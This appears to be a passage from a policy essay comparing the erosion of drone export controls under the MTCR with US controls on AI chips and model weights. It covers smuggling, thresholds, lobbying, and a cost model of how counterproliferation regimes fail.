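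A second summary, which ChatGPT wrote for the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, gives a plausible reason for the focus on data. Autonomous drones can often run on chips below the export thresholds, while data on how to fly without GPS or dodge enemy fire has few civilian uses. But training data would be harder to control than chips, which officials can count, because anyone can copy a file. The point about monopoly is much more convincing for drones than for the best AI chips.

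Defenders of the chip controls dispute Lewis's alternative. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that the White House is counting on hardware sales to keep buyers on American software, a strategy borrowed from 5G telephone networks that doesn't suit AI. Developers have already made DeepSeek's V4-Pro run on Huawei's chips, which supports this argument. If Chinese companies can switch easily, selling them H200s gives them compute without keeping them as customers.

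Other defenders of the controls blame how the government enforces them. CNAS's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) says that officials mostly punish violations after the fact and should instead look for smuggling routes and shell companies in advance. Blaming enforcement is a reasonable reading of the smuggling figures, but it can excuse any failure, because enforcement could always have been better.

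The defenders' best evidence is that four years after the first AI chip rule, Chinese companies were still paying smugglers for Nvidia chips and renting them abroad, so they evidently could not get enough equivalent substitutes. Jordan, by contrast, had Chinese drones within about two years of being refused American ones. Lewis could answer, perhaps rightly, that four years is too short a test for a chip industry.

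### Six causes compared

The table rates six causes of the erosion of drone export controls. The United States has no general control on model weights in force, so the ratings for weights are estimates of how each cause would affect a control like the one BIS removed in November 2026.

| Cause | Drones | Chips | Weights | Evidence that decides it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable suppliers outside the agreement | Strong, except for the largest drones | Weak but growing | Strong | What refused buyers do next |
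| A threshold that stops matching the danger | Moderate | Moderate, because BIS revises it | Strong | How long dangerous products stay below it |
| A move from rare to ordinary use | Strong | Strong for other countries, weaker for China | Strong | Whether officials must refuse harmless buyers |
| Exporters' pressure on their government | Moderate | Strong | Weak for files, strong for access | Whether policy changes after lobbying |
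| A decision rule that blocks amendment | Strong | Absent from American rules | Absent from American rules | Whether widely supported changes fail |
| Freedom to reinterpret alone | Strong | Strong | Strong | Whether practice changes without partners' consent |

### Suppliers outside the agreement

China and Turkey gave buyers plenty of choice among drones that fire small missiles. China never joined the MTCR, and Turkey's TB2 is too small to fall under the regime's presumption of denial. Buyers had much less choice among Category I drones, at least until Turkey began exporting the Akıncı.

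A country can't enter the advanced AI chip market the way Turkey entered the drone market. Turkey began developing the Anka in 2004 and was flying the TB2 twelve years later. A maker of advanced chips needs lithography machines that only ASML builds, a factory able to use them, and high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. American companies also control much of what customers do with the chips. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) notes that even when partner countries build "sovereign" AI and decide how to configure it, the chips, the best models and the cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control.

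Huawei is the main exception, and it still can't make enough chips for China. The rating in the table should change if Huawei starts exporting AI chips in large numbers while Chinese companies stop paying a premium for smuggled ones. A few sales abroad would not be enough, because Huawei might make them for prestige even if it didn't have enough chips for its customers in China.

Foreign suppliers already offer capable model weights. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as a cheap Chinese model that anyone can download, with sophisticated coding abilities and few guardrails. Its release led Washington to consider restrictions on Chinese models. Import restrictions can protect American users, but they don't keep the model from anyone else. The United States reached a similar point with small drones in August 2026, when it loosened its export controls and imposed import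 tariffs on the same day.

This cause could weaken without any American action. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable, whereas China kept selling its drones. But a Chinese company that stops publishing weights can still sell access over a network, so a foreign customer refused an American model could use a Chinese one instead.

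Software companies can also move more easily than chip factories. According to the Atlantic Council, dozens of governments added spyware to the Wassenaar lists in 2013, but some countries never joined, others enforced the controls loosely, and vendors relocated when one jurisdiction became stricter. A developer of large AI models is less mobile than a spyware vendor because it needs a lot of compute, but it can rent that compute in another country.

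### Thresholds and the danger they measure

The 500 kg payload threshold still corresponds to a simple nuclear warhead, but it was a poor measure of what most buyers wanted drones for, which was surveillance and firing small missiles at people. BIS gave a different reason for relaxing its controls on civil drones. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base* quotes the agency as saying that capabilities that once gave a military advantage had become cheap consumer goods, and that controls "have not kept pace".

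AI chips have both of the problems that Lewis describes in the old computer limits. Linking weaker chips is even the normal way to train a model. About 6,700 H20s match the processing power of 1,000 H100s, though the extra machines need more space, electricity and connections. BIS has partly dealt with this through its 2023 performance density measure and its November 2026 limit on what a data centre may provide to Chinese companies, which counts all the centre's chips together.

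BIS has also been much quicker than the MTCR's members to fix its thresholds. It took eleven months to close the gap that Nvidia used for the A800, and it stopped H20 sales about eighteen months into the 2023 rule. According to CNAS (2025), the government strengthened the chip controls in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The MTCR's members took almost six years to make their first major revision and have never agreed on a new threshold for large drones. However, each fix to the chip rules affected only later sales, so Chinese companies kept the A800s, H800s and H20s they already had.

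A fixed threshold becomes stricter over time for chips but looser for model weights. In 2022, an H100 had 3.3 times the processing power at which BIS required a licence. A typical Blackwell chip has 7.5 times that threshold, so a fixed threshold leaves Chinese buyers further behind the best chip on sale. Exporters then ask the government to raise the threshold. For weights, a fixed limit on training compute becomes looser every year because training becomes more efficient.

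*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) warns that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of almost 7,800 in five years. Progress may slow well before then, but even a much lower rate would soon make a fixed threshold useless.

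### From rare to ordinary use

In 1987 hardly anyone wanted to buy a large drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that American refusals to export them became harder to defend as more countries and armed groups acquired drones and the US Air Force came to rely on them. Wider use also made it stranger to treat a Reaper as a missile, and the Mitchell Institute (2022) cited the spread of drones in arguing that the United States should define them as aircraft.

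AI chips were in ordinary use before the government controlled them. Officials never claimed that most buyers wanted chips for weapons, and they restricted sales mainly by country. This may be why the controls on China survived, while the government dropped the Diffusion Rule without ever enforcing it. That rule would have capped chip imports by many countries whose buyers were mostly harmless.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* had warned that such countries might gradually move away from American technology. It also noted that the rule gave developers there a reason to publish their models' weights, since the controls no longer applied to a model trained on American chips once its weights were public.

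In November 2026, BIS extended the licence requirement to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. This extension is a better test than the controls on China, because most data centre customers in these five countries are presumably not fronts for Chinese companies. If legitimate operators wait months for chips while Chinese companies get them another way, the five governments will have the same complaint as Jordan.

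The problem is more severe for model weights because people use the same model to fix software and to break into it. In June 2026, the government stopped hundreds of millions of people from using Fable 5 because it was worried about a few of them. Rasser (2026) responded in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* by calling for a less drastic option. Officials always had one with drones, since they could refuse to sell them to Jordan without grounding Britain's Reapers.

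### Exporters and their government

General Atomics and its supporters campaigned for years to loosen the drone rule, but large drones were a small part of American arms exports. Nvidia has far more at stake and far more influence. Its market value reached a record $5 trillion in October 2025 (AI Frontiers). In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls "a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). On 3 December, he met President Trump and discussed the controls (Fortune, 2025). Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

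The timing doesn't prove that Huang caused the decision, since Trump had other reasons to want an agreement with Beijing. But the government had its own financial interest in the sales, through its 15 percent share of H20 revenue and its tariff on H200s.

Researchers at the Federal Reserve found that chip controls had reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion, according to Lawfare. That is only 3 percent of what Nvidia alone was worth in October 2025. Lewis says that export controls drove American machine tool companies out of business in the 1980s. The chip controls have not had that effect, and Nvidia grew much larger while they were in force.

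Members of Congress such as Duncan Hunter pressed for more drone sales, whereas Fortune found broad support in Congress for controls on AI exports, though members were divided over the 15 percent deal. In November 2026 the White House issued a strict new rule despite Nvidia's interest in selling. Exporters are therefore pressing harder over chips than they did over drones, but they also face stronger opposition.

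American developers rarely sell the weights of their best models, so a ban on exporting the files would cost them little. They also have commercial reasons to stop rivals from copying their models. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic has cracked down on Chinese distillation through subsidiaries in Singapore, and that the White House described distillation as a national security concern in April 2026. Developers of closed models can gain from keeping their weights away from competitors, unlike drone makers, who gained nothing when the government refused their customers.

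Model developers' interests change when the government restricts access to their models, because they earn money by selling that access to foreigners. Developers that publish their weights have different interests. In July 2026, companies sent the government a joint letter on open-weight models, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Axios that excellent open models "should be used". Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who wants to run open models.

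### Vetoes and unilateral changes

The MTCR's consensus rule gave every member a veto, which made the drone entry almost impossible to amend, but members could easily ignore the entry because each had discretion in applying it. The chip controls suggest that this kind of erosion can happen without a veto. Nobody could veto an American chip rule, yet the United States loosened its policy on the H200 much as it had on slow drones. In both cases, the loosening needed only a government that wanted to sell and was free to decide alone.

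The United States has used this freedom both to tighten and to loosen chip controls, whereas its reinterpretations of the drone rule only loosened it. Lawfare's article calls the changes "seesawing" and warns that they could combine the disadvantages of both policies, because China gets occasional legal access to advanced technology while American companies lose the stable market that would encourage them to invest in research. The Federal Reserve researchers also found that Chinese companies affected by the controls turned to suppliers outside the United States, including Chinese ones. A customer that has redesigned its systems for Huawei's chips may not return to American suppliers when Washington loosens the controls.

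For model weights, the United States has the most freedom and the fewest settled rules. An ally could accuse Washington of breaking the spirit of the MTCR when Washington exempted the Reaper. An ally that lost access to Fable 5 had no comparable promise to cite, because there was no agreed text for the June 2026 directive to depart from.

### Aiming at a rival instead of a weapon

The MTCR covers a class of weapon regardless of the buyer, so it caused disputes with friendly countries. The AI chip controls mainly target China. As long as that remains true, American allies can buy what they need and have less reason to lobby Washington or look for another supplier. This removes an important source of pressure in the drone case, where critics nearly always objected to restrictions on sales to Jordan or the Emirates, not China.

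Aiming the controls at China also has drawbacks. China is a much larger market than all the refused drone buyers together, and it has the engineers and money to build a replacement. The controls also aren't based on a common rule that other governments could adopt. A country like Brazil can agree that nobody should spread nuclear-capable missiles, but it has little reason of its own to keep chips from its largest trading partner.

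A control aimed at a rival is best suited to the most advanced chipmaking machines, because they have one maker, few ordinary buyers and no supplier outside the control. It is least suited to model weights, because a developer can check where a customer is only until it publishes the weights, after which people in any country can download them.

### What changes when copies are free

*Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that a thief can copy stolen weights across the internet, but nobody can copy stolen centrifuges or uranium ore. A single failure therefore does more damage to a control on weights than to one on physical goods. Suppose five developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of losing the weights to someone who publishes them. The chance that at least one model becomes public is 23 percent in the first year and 54 percent over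 three years. By contrast, if one of five drone makers breaks an agreement, the buyer gets only as many drones as that company can build.

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that export controls have historically been far less effective on intangible goods such as software than on physical goods. American encryption controls are an example, although large models, unlike encryption software, need expensive chips to run.

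### How a control can weaken while policy stays the same

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens as an AI capability already demonstrated at the frontier becomes cheaper to reproduce. The cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Each actor compares this cost with what the capability is worth to it, so more actors want the capability every year. The counterproliferation regime tolerates access by only some of them and must stop the others. It fails if the burden of stopping them becomes more than it can sustain.

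In a hypothetical example, the capability costs $800 million at first, and the cost halves every year. With each halving, the number of actors willing to pay doubles. Governments accept ten users, spend $5 million a year to stop each additional one, and can afford $500 million in total.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Actors willing to pay | Actors to stop | Cost of stopping them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
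| 0 | $800 million | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $400 million | 20 | 10 | $50 million |
| 2 | $200 million | 40 | 30 | $150 million |
| 3 | $100 million | 80 | 70 | $350 million |
| 4 | $50 million | 160 | 150 | $750 million |

The regime fails in year 4, even though governments have not changed the rules or cut the budget. An export control that doubles the cost of the capability delays every row by a year, so the regime fails in year 5. Cheaper enforcement delays failure longer. If monitoring costs $100 million a year plus $1 million for each actor, the bill is $410 million in year 5 and exceeds the budget only in year 6.

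Sytsma concludes that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. RAND's summary of the model doesn't name the conditions, but the example suggests what they might be:

- The cost of the capability keeps falling.
- The lower cost attracts more actors than the regime is willing to tolerate.
- The burden of stopping them grows beyond what the regime can sustain.

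On this reading, governments can do little to stop the first cause, because it comes from technical progress around the world. They can influence the second by tolerating more users. They can influence the third by finding enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly, such as checking a few chip factories and large data centres rather than investigating every possible user of a downloaded model.

Export controls mainly affect actors for whom the capability is barely worth its cost. In year 4 of the example, doubling the cost deters the 80 actors that value the capability at between $50 million and $100 million, but not the 80 that value it more. Controls also cause shorter delays when costs fall faster. If costs fell sixfold a year instead of halving, doubling the cost would delay actors by less than five months.

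The model fits drones fairly well. As drones became easier to build, more countries could make or buy armed ones, regardless of the MTCR's rules. The model may also explain why the spread of large drones has not yet led to the attack the MTCR's founders feared. A buyer without nuclear weapons still needs a nuclear warhead, and other controls keep those scarce.

Sytsma recommends using the delay from export controls to secure the scarce inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm. A model that helps someone design a dangerous virus, for example, is of limited use without laboratory materials. His advice is hardest to follow for hacking, the capability that led to the June 2026 directive, because an attacker needs little besides a computer and an internet connection. Defenders instead have to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

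### Design features and objections to them

Scheduled reviews would address outdated thresholds. The Commerce Department already has an advisory committee of industry and government experts that meets quarterly and advises on control parameters, according to CNAS (2023). Governments could add a requirement to confirm or change each threshold every six months and publish the reason. The main objection is that buyers who know the review date can stockpile before it, as Chinese companies did before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. The CNAS report notes that the government already withholds news of coming controls for longer than companies would like. Reviews would also give exporters a regular opportunity to lobby. The case for reviews is stronger for limits on training compute, because stockpiling matters less there and the thresholds go out of date faster.

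End-use conditions let a government approve ordinary sales and still object to dangerous uses. The November 2026 limit on data centres with Chinese customers works this way. Its main weakness is that a front company can hide the real customer. Strict conditions can also send buyers elsewhere, and Chinese drones appealed to buyers partly because they came with fewer conditions. Chip buyers are less likely to switch while Nvidia's chips are much better than the alternatives.

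Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends layered controls on compute, on what users may ask a model to do and at what scale, and on who can reach frontier systems through the cloud. An adversary would find it much harder to get round all three than one or two. The main weakness, according to Chatham House, is that if each country builds its own version, people will evade the controls through the gaps between them. Limiting what users may ask also requires companies to monitor ordinary customers, and allies may not want an American company to have that power.

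A shared agreement could make controls easier to tighten than to loosen. Any member could tighten a control at once in an emergency, but would have to notify the others and get a majority to agree before relaxing one. This would have made the drone decision of 2020 and the H200 decision of January 2026 harder to take alone. But controls that are easy to add and hard to remove tend to accumulate, and CoCom ended up defending limits on personal computers that anyone could buy. An expiry date on emergency controls would help with that. A more basic problem is that the United States has no obvious reason to give others a say over its exports.

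GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* proposes keeping the controls and adding financing, training and trade agreements to make American AI the default in important markets. If Washington had offered Jordan an attractive drone on good terms, Jordan would have had little reason to buy from China. But promotion places more chips in more countries, and even a legitimate customer in a friendly country can become a suspected route to China, as Megaspeed did. The government may also be less eager to investigate sales it wants to promote.

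Some critics would rely much less on denial. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that U.S. export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate AI better at home. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, thinks a serious nonproliferation regime would be ineffective and would damage freedom, and prefers to make society more resilient. One advantage of resilience is that it doesn't fail when one supplier defects. But Hendrycks and colleagues think terrorists armed with AI could do harm on an unprecedented scale. A hospital or a water company also can't repair its systems as fast as someone can download a new model.
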